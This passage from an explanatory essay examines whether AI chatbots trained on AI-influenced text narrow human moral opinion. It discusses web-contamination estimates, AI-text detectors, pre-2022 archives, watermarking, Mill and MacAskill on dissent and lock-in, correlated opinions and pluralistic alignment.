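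People's ability to correct the AI also matters. According to *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026), Collins and colleagues simulated a population that could learn from an AI that tracked the population's average. Easy copying alone brought no lasting benefit to the population, but it did help when people could learn for themselves after a copied answer failed. This safeguard is probably weaker in ethics, because someone who copies a bad moral judgement may never see it fail the way a bad recipe does.

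### An experiment that could close the gap

All these models assume that the feedback exists, which an experiment would have to demonstrate. Qiu and colleagues call for randomised trials, which they suggest AI companies could run on their own chatbots. Outside researchers could use a browser extension that alters a chatbot's replies. To test the whole loop, a trial would also have to retrain the model on what participants wrote.

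Researchers could randomly divide 2,000 volunteers into 40 communities of 50 and give each community its own copy of a model. Participants would discuss moral questions with it for a month. In half of the communities, the researchers would then retrain the model on the participants' messages and ratings. In the other half, they would retrain it on the same amount of material from people who had never used it. The two halves would therefore differ only in whether the model learned from people it had influenced. The researchers would repeat the discussions and retraining for five generations.

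Before the trial and after each generation, participants would give their verdicts, confidence and reasons on issues such as eating meat and euthanasia, without help from AI. Some questions should be ones they had never discussed with the model. The pattern of change would help identify the cause. If the model's own leanings were responsible, all the communities would move in the same direction. If the loop amplified each community's initial beliefs, members of a community would become more alike while the communities grew further apart.

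To test for lock-in after the last generation, the researchers would also have to present strong new arguments against each community's prevailing view, then withdraw the model and survey everyone again several months later. If opinions changed as readily as they had before the trial, the view had become dominant but not locked in.

Such a trial could easily miss a small effect, because each community would count as a single case. With 20 communities in each half, it would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.9 standard deviations between communities. Detecting a difference of 0.5 standard deviations would require more than 6,000 participants.

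An AI company could run a longer study using its ordinary product. It would train two versions of its next model, identical except that one learned from recent users' conversations and ratings. It would then randomly assign each consenting user to one of them. Researchers would first check whether the two versions answered moral questions differently, then spend a year or more tracking what the users wrote about ethics outside the product. They would repeat the comparison with the next pair of models, each trained on its own group's conversations.

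## How much moral text free of AI influence is left?

To measure how far the loop has changed moral opinion, researchers need moral text that no model has influenced. Developers also need it to counteract the loop. The safest source is text collected before late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

### Old text and old steel

In *Model Collapse and the Right to Uncontaminated Human-Generated Data*, Burden, Chiodo and colleagues compare text free of AI influence to steel made before the first nuclear explosions in 1945. Later steel contains radioactive traces, so manufacturers of nuclear and medical sensors needed the older metal. A developer who wants to avoid model-written text can likewise use pages collected before chatbots became common.

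In this narrow sense, the old text is almost entirely free of AI influence. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* used pages from Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that has regularly copied the public web since 2008 and publishes the copies. Pangram 4, a commercial program for detecting AI writing, flagged two of the 20,100 pages collected from 2019 to 2021.

Other software had affected online text long before ChatGPT. Spammers generated pages automatically, and site owners published unchecked machine translations. Recommendation systems influenced which moral arguments people saw, and probably how they wrote if they wanted an audience. So although text from 2021 is almost free of chatbots' influence, it doesn't show what people would have written without any software.

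The comparison with steel fails in two other ways. Manufacturers use up old steel, whereas developers can copy old text and train on it repeatedly. Moral text also goes out of date, while steel from 1940 is as useful as it ever was.

It can also be hard to tell how old a text is. Burden and colleagues point out that anyone can change a date stamp, so a post that first appears in a 2025 crawl and claims to be from 2019 may be new. A copy in a 2019 crawl is much stronger evidence that the post is that old.

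In *Will we run out of data?* (2024), Villalobos and colleagues estimated that the stock of public human text held about 300 trillion usable tokens. They forecast that developers would be training on all of it at some point between 2026 and 2032 if trends continued. Burden and colleagues have since argued that uncontaminated text is becoming scarce and is at risk of "extinction". Archived copies of older text still exist, so the word fits new text better. Burden and colleagues also note that email, messaging and grammar-checking services hold vast amounts of text from before 2022 that was never public.

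Nobody seems to have measured how much of the stock is moral argument. If it were one token in a thousand, that would be 300 billion tokens, far more than anyone could read. But a few familiar disputes could account for most of them, so the total would be a poor guide to how many people had written about a less familiar question.

### How much of the web do models write?

Published estimates range from a tenth to a half, mainly because researchers counted different pages. *The uneven rise* covers all pages in a crawl, old or new, that have at least 500 characters of main text. Its researchers sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 crawls, taking extra pages from rare kinds of site and reweighting the results to match the whole crawl.

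Bestvater, Smith and colleagues at the Pew Research Center in the US drew 10,000 English pages at random from each of 49 crawls in the same archive for *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026). Dolezal, Alam and colleagues looked only at new pages for *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (2026). They sampled English pages by the month in which the Internet Archive, another public web archive, first saved them, and tested the longest paragraph on each page.

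The highest figure comes from *AI now writes as many online articles as humans* (2026), by the marketing firm Graphite. According to *The uneven rise*, Graphite did not use a probability sample and reported no margin of error.

| | Pages counted | Date | Share with AI text |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The uneven rise* | All languages, any age | August 2026 | 24% |
| *The uneven rise* | English only, any age | August 2026 | 33% |
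| Bestvater and colleagues | English, any age | July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English, dated after ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | English, newly archived | Mid-2025 | 35% |
| Graphite | English articles, newly published | Early 2026 | Nearly half |

AI text makes up a larger share of new pages than of all pages because humans wrote most of the web's older text. As new pages are added, the overall share can therefore keep rising even when the share among new pages is steady. Graphite found little change in the share among new articles from early 2025 to early 2026, while *The uneven rise* estimates that the overall share grew by about 8 percentage points a year over roughly the same period.

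The two figures of 35 percent support each other less than they seem to. One covers pages first archived around mid-2025, and the other covers everything dated since November 2022. Pew Research Center explains in its methodology that only 10 to 15 percent of pages carry a publication date and that these are not a random subset. Both teams also used detectors from the company Pangram.

It is unclear why two studies of the same archive, using the same version of Pangram's detector, put the AI share of English pages at 10 and 33 percent. Bestvater and colleagues reported the lower figure, which is the raw share of pages flagged. The detector flagged about 1 percent of pages from before ChatGPT, and in other tests it caught about 72 percent of AI-written English text. Correcting for both errors would raise the lower figure only to about 13 percent.

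The choice of pages explains more of the gap. *The uneven rise* excludes about 42 percent of pages in the archive because they have too little main text. If none of these contained AI text, its estimate of 33 percent would fall to about 19 percent of all English pages. The rest of the gap may come from the teams' different thresholds and methods of extracting text.

*The uneven rise* corrects for errors much more carefully, but its range of 22.9 to 24.4 percent for the AI share of the whole web looks too narrow. Its second detector, Binoculars, flagged AI pages hardly more often than human ones, so the estimate depends mainly on Pangram. The correction assumes that Pangram catches 72 percent of AI text, a figure that comes largely from tests on models released around 2023. If Pangram catches 90 percent of current AI text, the overall share would be about 19 percent rather than 24. A safer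 conclusion is that models have written or edited between a tenth and a third of English pages.

### Where the human text remains

None of these studies measured moral text separately, but they show which parts of the web have the least AI text. *The uneven rise* puts the AI share at 29.5 percent on .com sites, 14.6 percent on .org sites and about 6 percent on .edu and .gov sites. Bestvater and colleagues found lower shares but the same ranking. AI text is also more common on sites that few others link to. The share is 11.6 percent in the most connected group and 27.5 percent in the least connected, which includes small businesses, local organisations and personal sites.

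A philosophy department's pages are more likely to be free of AI text than a personal blog or a local charity's site. A developer who used only the sites least likely to contain AI text would therefore collect moral views mainly from universities, governments and major publishers.

The estimates leave out most social media, because crawlers can't reach pages that block them or require a login. They also leave out short posts. Many people argue about ethics only in comments and replies, so the AI share of everyday moral argument could be much higher or lower than estimated.

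Dolezal and colleagues also compared the content of AI and human pages. The AI pages were more alike, with an average similarity of 0.070 compared with 0.053, and about twice as positive in tone. The researchers take this as a sign that the range of acceptable opinion online may be shrinking. But the comparison did not control for subject matter. If people use AI mostly for product pages, those pages would be similar and positive even if humans had written them.

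Developers filter web crawls before training, so the share of AI text that reaches a model may differ greatly from the share on the web. Suppose that 24 percent of pages contain AI text. A filter that removed 70 percent of these and 10 percent of human pages would reduce the share to about 10 percent. If a developer instead selected for polished prose and kept 40 percent of AI pages and 20 percent of human ones, the share would rise to 39 percent. These rates are invented, and no one seems to have published the real share for a major commercial model.

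### What a detector throws away

The share of flagged pages that are really AI-written depends on how common AI text is, as well as on the detector's accuracy. On crawls from before 2022, Pangram's open detector wrongly flagged 4.5 percent of English pages and 28.5 percent of bilingual pages (English plus another language). The table applies these rates to 10,000 pages of each kind, using the AI shares from *The uneven rise* and assuming the detector catches 72 percent of AI pages.

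| | English only | Bilingual |
|---|---|---|
| AI pages | 3,300 | 2,000 |
| Human pages | 6,700 | 8,000 |
| AI pages flagged | 2,376 | 1,440 |
| Human pages flagged | 302 | 2,280 |
| Human share of flagged pages | 11% | 61% |
| AI share of pages kept | 13% | 9% |

Humans would have written most of the bilingual pages this filter discarded. The developer would lose more than a quarter of the human writing on such pages, including moral writing by people who use two languages and perhaps draw on two traditions. AI text would still make up 9 percent of what remained.

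The errors cluster on particular sites, which suggests that page templates trigger them, so better text extraction might help. Pangram 4 wrongly flags human text as AI far less often, but it is priced by the word and was too expensive to use on the full sample in *The uneven rise*. In languages other than English, the open detector caught only 36 percent of AI text in a benchmark test, compared with 71 percent for Pangram 4. More than half of the non-English pages were in languages for which the researchers had no test data.

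Another approach is to judge a whole collection of text instead of single pages. *SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) compares a collection with a sample known to predate chatbots. It measures how varied the vocabulary is, how quickly phrase frequency falls among the rarer phrases, and how much three small language models differ in the predictability scores they give each text. AI text tends to have fewer rare phrases and more similar scores across the models. The further these measurements are from those of the old sample, in any direction, the more suspect the collection is.

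Myakala and colleagues could rank English collections by how much synthetic text they contained, but they tested the method only on a small scale, and it risked removing too much text. If people's writing changes over time for reasons unrelated to AI, new human text will also differ from the old sample and start to look contaminated.

Neither approach can identify a view that a person got from a chatbot and then expressed in her own words.

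### Whose moral views are missing

Text free of AI influence can still represent few people. In August 2026, 36 percent of crawled pages with enough text to analyse were in English alone, and another 25 percent were partly in English. Nearly all the rest were in other languages. Traditions that teach ethics through speech, ritual or family life leave much less text than those that publish sermons and essays. People who lack the time, education or safety to argue in public are missing from both old and new crawls.

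The gaps are larger in older text. For *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) assembled 38 gigabytes of text dating from 1221 to 2022. More than 99 percent of the documents are in English, and legal text makes up about 70 percent of the collection by length. For most of those centuries, few women or poor people could publish their moral views, so even a complete archive would mostly record the opinions of educated men.

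### Clean text grows old

Qiu and colleagues built the collection because they feared that AI would lock in present-day moral mistakes. They further trained an 8-billion and a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 on the text of each century from the 13th to the 21st, producing 18 models. They measured each model on 19 dimensions using 5,104 questions on moral dilemmas, values and worldviews, expanded from 1,868 in existing tests.

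The texts differ greatly by period. Qiu and colleagues tracked five value dimensions across the nine centuries and found that religion peaked in the 16th, during the Reformation, then fell sharply after the 17th. Models trained only on an archive sealed in 1600 would still reflect the importance religion had then.

Part of that fall may come from a change in the sources. Early English Books Online, a large part of the collection, consists of works printed before about 1700, while most of the legal text is modern. Court rulings mention God less often than early printed books do, even if their writers are equally devout. The historical models also represent people of their time imperfectly, because Llama 3 had already been trained on the modern web before it was trained on any text from the 13th century.

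One of *ProgressGym*'s tests simulates the feedback loop. A historical model represents the public, and an AI learns from that model's answers. At each step, the simulated public moves towards the next century's values but also learns from the AI's output. The AI scores well if the public ends up close to the values that later centuries held. This scoring assumes that later values are better.

A developer today faces a similar choice between a clean archive and current text. Suppose that 40 percent of human text condemned eating meat in 2022, and that this share rises by 1 percentage point a year. By 2026, an archive from 2022 would understate condemnation by 4 points. Suppose also that models write 35 percent of new text, and that the share of their text condemning meat-eating is 10 points lower than the human share. New text would then understate condemnation by 3.5 points, so it would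 already be slightly more accurate than the archive.

If opinion shifted only a tenth of a point a year, the archive would stay more accurate for 35 years. An archive is therefore most useful on questions where opinion changes slowly, and it is no help on questions that barely existed when it closed, such as whether it is wrong to let a chatbot write a letter of condolence.

Averages also understate an archive's value, because it keeps rare views and arguments that later text may have lost. Developers could mix archived and later text, since adding human text to each training set limits the narrowing of views. But the archive would then pull every model towards the opinions of the archive's date. If half of each training set came from the 2022 archive, and 60 percent of human text condemned meat in 2042, the text would understate that share by nearly 12 points.

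Even if no model is trained on an archive, researchers can use it to calibrate detectors or to check whether a new model can still state the moral arguments that people made before chatbots.

### Archives, watermarks and signatures

Public archives such as Common Crawl could preserve more moral text if they deliberately saved pages in neglected languages and recorded when they saved them. A trustworthy date shows that a text existed by then, but for text saved since 2022, it can't show whether a person or a model wrote it.

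A watermark is a hidden pattern added to text as a model writes it. Typically, the software slightly favours a secret selection of words, and anyone with the secret can test for the pattern later. This can identify long, unedited text from models whose developers cooperate. But people can remove the pattern by paraphrasing, or use an open model that never adds one, so the lack of a watermark doesn't show that a person wrote the text. Several countries have passed laws that rely on watermarks or detection, and Dolezal and colleagues think these may be inadequate.

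One proposal is to verify that a text has a human origin, using cryptographic records like those of C2PA, a technical standard for attaching a signed history to a file. Such a record can show who signed a text and which software reported changes to it. It can't rule out that the signer copied an essay from a chatbot on another screen, or got her argument from one the day before. Requiring signatures might also discourage people from writing about abortion or leaving a religion if they could do so safely only under a false name. A training set limited to signed text could therefore lose the moral views that are most dangerous to hold.

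Burden and colleagues are more concerned with who can use clean text. They fear that companies with large collections from before 2022 will have a lasting advantage over newcomers. They propose that a trusted body, such as an international organisation, hold the data, that developers pay to use it, and that a fund pass some of the money to the main contributors. They doubt that existing European competition law would give newcomers access, because a newcomer would have to prove that a dominant company had abused its position by refusing it, and such cases take years.

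The advantage is greater for private messages than for public webpages, since anyone can download Common Crawl's old archives. Private messages also probably include moral conversations unlike anything on the public web. Companies could cite privacy to justify refusing access to them. Burden and colleagues mention federated learning, in which a developer trains a model on data without receiving a copy, but the people who wrote the messages would still need to agree.

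## Is moral convergence driven by AI a harm or a form of progress?

Archives, signatures and rules on access are worthwhile only if people lose something when moral opinion narrows, and sometimes they gain instead. Many educated Europeans defended slavery in 1700, and almost nobody does now. The diversity of opinion on slavery fell steeply over those centuries, yet hardly anyone wants the lost views back. Variety of opinion seems to have no value in itself, so anyone who objects to convergence has to explain why the missing views were valuable.

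### The case for progress

In *The Expanding Circle* (1981), the philosopher Peter Singer explains why better reasoning should make people's views converge. Human concern began with relatives and neighbours. But someone who defends her conduct to a stranger has to offer reasons the stranger could accept, and "it benefits my family" isn't one. Once she argues this way, she will find it hard to explain why the interests of foreigners, or of animals, should count for less. If Singer is right, growing agreement may just mean that more people have followed the same argument.

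*Beyond the Expanding Circle* objects that this picture conflates which beings count with how much they count. Two chatbots could both tell users that hens matter morally, while one recommends giving up eggs and the other paying a little more for them.

In *The Ethical Project* (2011), Philip Kitcher treats ethics as a social technology that early humans developed because their limited concern for one another kept causing conflict. A change counts as progress if it deals with such problems better, so his account does not presuppose moral truths to be discovered. Shared rules usually work better than disputed ones, so Kitcher can welcome some convergence. But he wants people to settle moral disputes through a discussion that represents everyone affected, and a rule that merely spread through training data would not meet that standard.

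Buchanan and Powell, in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), recognise several kinds of moral progress. They distrust accounts that fix in advance what the right morality contains, because people can be wrong about morality. Tiribelli (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Moral Progress*, gives examples of the different kinds. People may stop condemning sex outside marriage, start condemning unequal pay for women, or develop a new concept such as sexual harassment.

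In Buchanan and Powell's theory, large-scale moral progress requires many people to examine their own moral rules critically, which they will do only in favourable conditions. Tiribelli describes these conditions as technology that spreads ideas, free discussion with dispersed control over the means of communication, contact with people who live differently, and a habit of giving reasons instead of appealing to authority or tradition. Gains can also be lost. Buchanan and Powell (2016), in *Toward a Naturalistic Theory of Moral Progress*, argue that people develop moralities that exclude outsiders partly in response to signs that those outsiders are a threat.

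Chatbots could improve several of these conditions. A girl whose village expects her to marry the man her father picks can ask a chatbot how people elsewhere arrange marriages, and what reasons they give, without her neighbours finding out. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people may attend more closely to a model's moral arguments because it seems impersonal and they don't suspect it of having a motive. Clay and Ontiveros, in *Philosophers Ought to Develop, Theorize About, and Use Philosophically Relevant AI*, think AI tools could change philosophy as much as writing did, and expect them to speed up philosophical progress considerably.

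Control over communication is the weak point, since a few companies run the most widely used models. Tiribelli thinks that AI undermines the conditions for progress, but her evidence concerns algorithms that sort people into like-minded groups. A chatbot that gave every group the same answer would have the opposite fault, but in both cases people would encounter fewer unfamiliar moral views.

History also supports AI-driven convergence less than the example of slavery suggests. In 1688, four Quakers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, signed a protest against slavery. Several Quaker meetings considered it, but none acted on it, and Philadelphia's Quakers did not forbid their members to own slaves until 1776. A model trained on the English writing of 1688 would probably have presented slavery as acceptable, and each pass through the loop could have made that view more common. Abolition shows that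 agreement on a correct view is valuable, but it does not support a process that favours whatever view is already common.

Today's common views are probably better than those of 1688, but people in 1688 may have been just as confident in theirs. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, the philosopher William MacAskill pointed out that if the Nazis had won the war, people would now regard the result as moral progress. *Vindicating Moral Progress* (Blog of the APA, 2021) raises the general difficulty that every claim of progress relies on some moral standard, and people disagree about which one to use.

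### Mill's reasons for protecting dissent

John Stuart Mill gave the best-known account of why minority views are valuable in *On Liberty* (1859). He argued that the dissenter may be right, as the Germantown Quakers were. In the chapter *Of the Liberty of Thought and Discussion*, he wrote that someone who refuses to hear an opinion because she is sure it is false treats her own certainty as absolute certainty.

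Mill thought that more often each side has part of the truth. Kirgis found that models judge disloyalty more leniently than Americans do. A man who thinks employees should never embarrass their company may be wrong about whistleblowers but right that they owe something to colleagues whose jobs depend on the firm. If nobody holds his view, people have little reason to press that point.

Mill also thought that people who never have to defend a true belief forget why they hold it. It becomes one of the "dead beliefs" that people keep without feeling or understanding them. Advice from machines could speed this up. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, discuss the risk that people lose moral skills when a machine advises them, but also think such advice can improve people under the right conditions. Hedoin, in *AI and Individuality*, applies Mill to AI more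 broadly. He accepts that AI can widen what people know, but fears that only a minority will turn that knowledge into understanding.

Mill argued against suppressing opinions, but the feedback loop can make moral views converge without anyone suppressing them. Simpson argues in *The Connected City of Ideas* that the familiar picture of a marketplace of ideas makes people worry mainly about authoritarian control of content, when they should worry more about communication tools becoming uniform. Mill's reasons mostly still apply, because a correct minority view does no good if people hardly ever encounter it, whether a government banned it or a chatbot gives it in one answer out of a thousand.

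His argument also allows for convergence. He expected that as humanity improved, people would stop disputing more and more doctrines, and he considered this necessary and, where the doctrines were true, beneficial. He wanted a substitute for the missing opponents, such as the questioning in Plato's dialogues, so that people would still have to understand the case against their beliefs.

A chatbot could defend an unpopular view on request, and may do it better than most believers could. This would not have fully satisfied Mill, who thought people had to hear arguments from those who actually believed them. *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models* (2026) reaches a related conclusion from Jürgen Habermas's theory of moral argument. On that theory, a chatbot isn't a proper partner in discussion, because it adapts to what the user types and does not reflect on its norms and change its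 conduct accordingly.

A committed opponent raises her objection even when nobody wants to hear it. The four men who signed the 1688 Germantown petition against slavery did not wait for slaveholders to ask for the other side. But a chatbot that presents the opposing case only when asked will be most useful to people who already suspect they are wrong.

Whether these losses outweigh the gains is partly an empirical matter. Blasi explains in *Is John Stuart Mill's On Liberty Obsolete?* that Mill defended free discussion because he thought it had the best overall consequences, and that digital technology may have changed the facts he relied on.

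### MacAskill on lock-in

Mill assumed that later generations could correct a mistaken consensus, but MacAskill worries that they may not be able to. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), he compares society to molten glass, which people can shape only until it cools. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) calls three claims behind this comparison contentious: that society is relatively malleable now, that people can shape its future values, and that malleable societies tend to become rigid.

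MacAskill would prefer a morally exploratory world, with guiding values that are open-minded and still subject to revision. In a passage that Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023) discusses, he writes that if lock-in has to happen, open-minded values would be better than parochial ones, but that avoiding it altogether would be better still. His ideal is a "long reflection", a secure period of perhaps many centuries in which people would work out what a good society is before doing anything irreversible. In *Better Futures* (2025), he argues that the best futures are a narrow target. If so, unplanned convergence will probably miss it.

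His essay *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), part of the same series, uses Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's definition of global value lock-in, in which powerful actors could have adopted many different values beforehand, but afterwards all hold values from a much smaller set and are very unlikely to adopt any others. This definition concerns powerful actors, whereas Qiu and colleagues' model of lock-in concerns a whole population. So the public could come to agree about meat without this kind of lock-in, and a government could lock in its own values while the public still disagreed.

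Most of the mechanisms in MacAskill's essay are also much stronger than a feedback loop in training data. They include advanced AI that enforces a constitution indefinitely and rulers who never die. The closest one starts from the physicist Max Planck's suggestion that science usually advances because older scientists die. MacAskill wonders whether moral progress similarly depends on new minds that learn from scratch "without putting too heavy a thumb on the scales", and he fears that people who can design their successors will build in the morality of their own time. A model trained largely on its predecessors' text would have a mild form of this problem, and so might children who take most of their moral questions to chatbots.

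The economist Robin Hanson is sceptical of the remedy. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, published on Overcoming Bias, he doubts that deliberation by experts has changed values much so far. He also thinks that any authority strong enough to organise a long reflection, or to limit competition between nations, could freeze values itself. MacAskill acknowledges part of this difficulty as a paradox: people may have to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in. Protection for free speech is a plausible example. A regulator that tried to keep models' moral output varied would face the same problem, since someone would have to decide which views to include.

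### Who loses a say

Convergence can also wrong the people whose views disappear, even if those views were mistaken. Traditions that teach through speech and ritual, for example, contribute little to the text that models learn from. If families everywhere adopted a model's view of what adult children owe their parents, many of them would be following a consensus that their communities had little part in forming.

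Being outnumbered is not in itself an injustice. People who think the Earth is flat lost influence because others examined their reasons and found them bad. A group has a stronger complaint when it loses influence because it wrote less, or because a filter discarded its pages, and nobody considered its reasons.

Rios-Sialer argues that homogenisation harms everyone, not only minorities, because people who encounter too little diversity may become less able to interpret their own experience. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) reviews the evidence and concludes that the harms documented to date outweigh the successes in fostering diversity. Much of that evidence concerns style and idea generation, so it supports only a weaker conclusion about morality. Chatbots can also help people who write with difficulty or in a second language to express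 their views, although the finished text may sound more extreme than the writers are.

One response to uniform advice is to personalize it. *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself* (Giubilini, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposes moral advisers trained on a person's own writing. These advisers would infer the person's values and make them explicit. They could preserve differences between people, but they might also make each person less likely to change.

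In *Dropping Anchor in Rough Seas* (2025), the philosopher Matthieu Queloz raises the political objection that personal advisers can turn a social injustice into a private project of self-improvement. An underpaid carer might get excellent help living up to her ideal of patience and never hear that her employer is exploiting her. Queloz therefore wants the norms behind such advice to be open to public challenge.

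### When agreement counts as evidence

If a thousand people independently reach the same moral conclusion, their agreement seems to be some evidence that they are right. The strength of that evidence depends on whether they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each opinion is an estimate with some error, and everyone's error has the same variance. Averaging n independent estimates divides that variance by n. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, averaging divides it by only n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), which is the effective number of independent opinions. A thousand opinions whose errors have a correlation of 0.1 are therefore equivalent to 1,000/100.9, or about ten, independent opinions.

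| Correlation between errors | 10 opinions | 1,000 opinions | 1 million opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,000 | 1 million |
| 0.01 | 9 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

However many people agree, the effective number never exceeds 1/ρ. With a correlation of 0.1, the opinions of another 999,000 people add almost nothing.

A chatbot that everyone consults could therefore make each person more reliable but the crowd less reliable. Suppose it halves the variance of each person's error but raises the correlation between people's errors from 0.01 to 0.1. The variance of the thousand people's average error would then be more than four times what it was.

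The formula also applies to models' opinions. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, compares deciding which AI to rely on with deciding which human experts to trust. Someone might ask five chatbots a question about euthanasia and feel reassured when they all agree. If the chatbots' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the five answers count as fewer than two independent opinions.

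Asking one model to play many people doesn't capture the range of their views. In *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, Shi and Haupt tested whether seven models could reproduce the views of 277 professional philosophers. The simulated philosophers' views were systematically less varied than those of the real ones, so near-unanimous agreement among them would be poor evidence of a consensus in philosophy.

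All this assumes that moral questions have answers people can get wrong. If they don't, agreement may still be evidence of what people would accept after reflection, but it is weaker evidence when they all had help from the same adviser.

### Does it matter if the shared cause is a good argument?

A defender of AI-driven moral convergence could compare it to agreement in mathematics. Most mathematicians learned that there is no largest prime number from the same short proof, and nobody thinks this common source weakens the case. On this view, if a model gives a billion people a good moral argument, they will agree for a good reason, and it hardly matters that their opinions are correlated.

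This reply is partly right. The mathematicians' agreement is reassuring because each of them can check the proof. Suppose a moral argument has a 50 percent chance of being sound, and that careful readers accept 60 percent of sound arguments and 40 percent of unsound ones. If ten people assess it separately and seven accept it, the chance that it is sound rises to about 84 percent. If one person accepts it and nine copy her, the chance is only 60 percent, even though all ten agree.

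Readers of moral arguments may be even worse at telling sound ones from unsound ones. Lyu and colleagues' two chatbots moved people about equally far towards rival principles, so persuasiveness was weak evidence that an argument was sound. People used to the same fluent style of reasoning may also share blind spots, and their checks would then no longer be independent.

Queloz (2025) gives a further reason for caution. Truths about the physical world fit together, so a model can use what it has learned in one area to correct errors in another. Moral truths may not fit together in this way, because values such as honesty and kindness can make genuine but conflicting demands. To the extent that they don't, Queloz argues, progress in ethics will be harder for models, and people will be less able to rely on them to deliberate on their behalf. For example, a model's argument about when to tell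 a dying man the truth might be neat because it leaves out either honesty or kindness.

Singer, a utilitarian, would presumably reject the premise, because he thinks that apparent conflicts between values have a single correct resolution. Queloz's argument is conditional on ethics not being systematic, so it won't persuade anyone who thinks that ethics is. But philosophers have not settled that dispute, and a model that treated it as settled would narrow opinion on it.

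If the argument is good, people should use it to justify their conclusion. The number of people who accept the argument adds support only to the extent that they assessed it for themselves.

### Verdicts, reasons and concepts

People can reach the same verdict for different reasons, and they can use the same concepts to argue while disagreeing about everything else. The consequences of losing variety differ for verdicts, reasons, and concepts.

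A loss of variety in moral verdicts is the easiest to notice and sometimes the least worrying, as with the agreement that slavery is wrong. Variety in reasons can matter even when everyone reaches the same verdict. Suppose everyone came to oppose factory farming. If they objected only to the animals' pain, their opposition would disappear once a company bred hens that felt none. Some opposition would remain if people also cared about polluted rivers or the respect due to living things. Agreement reached for different reasons is also usually better evidence that a verdict is right, since different lines of reasoning are less likely to all be mistaken.

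Models can describe many kinds of reasons, but users may not encounter them. In *The AI Ethics Illusion*, Larson complains that models explain almost every ethical theory in the abstract, but that this breadth vanishes once someone asks a concrete question, such as whether to say something harsh to a partner. Users who already know which position to ask for may still be able to access this variety.

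People find it harder to ask for a concept when they have no name for it. Before American activists brought the term "sexual harassment" into use in the 1970s, many women knew that something was wrong at work but had no name for it that other people would understand. A model trained only on text from before then could have given fluent advice about flirting and office manners, with arguments on both sides, and still left out the concept a woman needed to state her complaint. Measures of variety in verdicts or reasons would not have detected the gap.

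### Questions to ask of a particular convergence

These arguments suggest some questions for judging a particular convergence. Did people change their minds because they found the reasons convincing, or because they kept seeing the same view? Could people who disagreed make themselves heard? Does the view hold up against strong objections? Could people reverse the convergence if they came to think the view was mistaken?

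A view can do poorly on the first question and still be right. War and economic interest helped to end slavery, and many people probably came to condemn it because their neighbours did. Confidence in that condemnation is justified today because it survives every serious challenge. Whether a view survives challenge is the question that deserves the most weight, because people can test a view long after they have forgotten how it spread. The last question is about whether people could change course, and does not imply that they should want to. For example, a society can keep slavery illegal permanently and still let anyone argue about why it is wrong.

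The questions favor some views of moral knowledge over others. Someone who thinks that moral knowledge comes from scripture or from elders may see no reason to test a true belief by argument. She could still accept the second question, because communities like hers are among those most likely to go unheard.

Suppose that in ten years most people shared the models' leniency towards disobedience, and judged the girl in Kirgis's study who takes the car after her curfew as mildly as the models do. Many liberal readers would welcome that change.

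People could pick up a lenient view of parental authority from a chatbot's tone without hearing any argument for it. Objections would also reach fewer people. Lee and colleagues found that models' answers about authority varied considerably with the identity the researchers assigned, so a user from a strict religious background might get a stricter answer that other users would not see. Nobody has tested whether the lenient view survives a good defence of parental authority. The change might still be an improvement, but nobody would yet have good grounds for calling it one. If it turned out to be a mistake, developers could retrain their models fairly quickly, but families that had changed how they raise children would find it harder to go back.

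The same readers might dislike a convergence against assisted dying. Suppose chatbots had contributed to it by making more people aware of disabled campaigners' argument that a legal right to die would put pressure on them to use it. Suppose patients who wanted the choice had answered the campaigners in public, and most people could explain both positions and still opposed legalisation after hearing the best replies. If parliament also had to reconsider the law every five years, this convergence would do well on every question. A reader who favoured assisted dying would have reason to take it seriously as possible progress. That reason would weaken if chatbots then stopped mentioning the patients' case unless someone asked, even if the polls stayed the same.

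## Can models be designed to keep moral discussion varied?

Developers could train chatbots to mention both sides' arguments on assisted dying even when nobody asks for them, but there are other ways to vary a model's answers. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three forms of pluralistic output, meaning answers that represent several reasonable views instead of one. A model with Overton pluralism presents the whole range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of ideas the public considers acceptable at a given time. A model with steerable pluralism adopts the perspective a user requests, and one with distributional pluralism gives each answer as often as people in a chosen population do.

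Suppose 70 percent of people in a country think doctors should be allowed to help dying patients end their lives, and 30 percent disagree. The table shows what each form would require on this question.

| | What the model does | Evidence of success |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | Gives the main arguments for and against in one reply | People on each side say the reply represents their view |
| Steerable | Argues as a Catholic or a disability campaigner when asked to | People with that perspective recognise it as theirs |
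| Distributional | Supports assisted dying in 70 of 100 separate conversations and opposes it in 30 | The shares match a survey |

Of the three kinds of pluralism, only distributional pluralism aims to keep each view's share of model-written text the same as its share among people. But it would serve individual users badly. For example, a woman asking about her dying father would get a verdict chosen partly by chance. Sorensen and colleagues recommend it mainly for simulating populations and testing surveys.

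Steerable pluralism helps only users who know which perspective to ask for. Broad labels such as "Catholic" also encourage stereotypes, because Catholics disagree with one another about assisted dying.

Overton pluralism requires someone to decide which answers are reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence supports it without settling the matter, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. They also allow developers to exclude answers for other reasons, such as safety. Under the popularity test, a model in 1688 would have presented the defence of slavery as reasonable and could have left out the arguments of the four Quakers who protested against it in Germantown. Those arguments might have passed the evidence test, but only if whoever applied it took them seriously.

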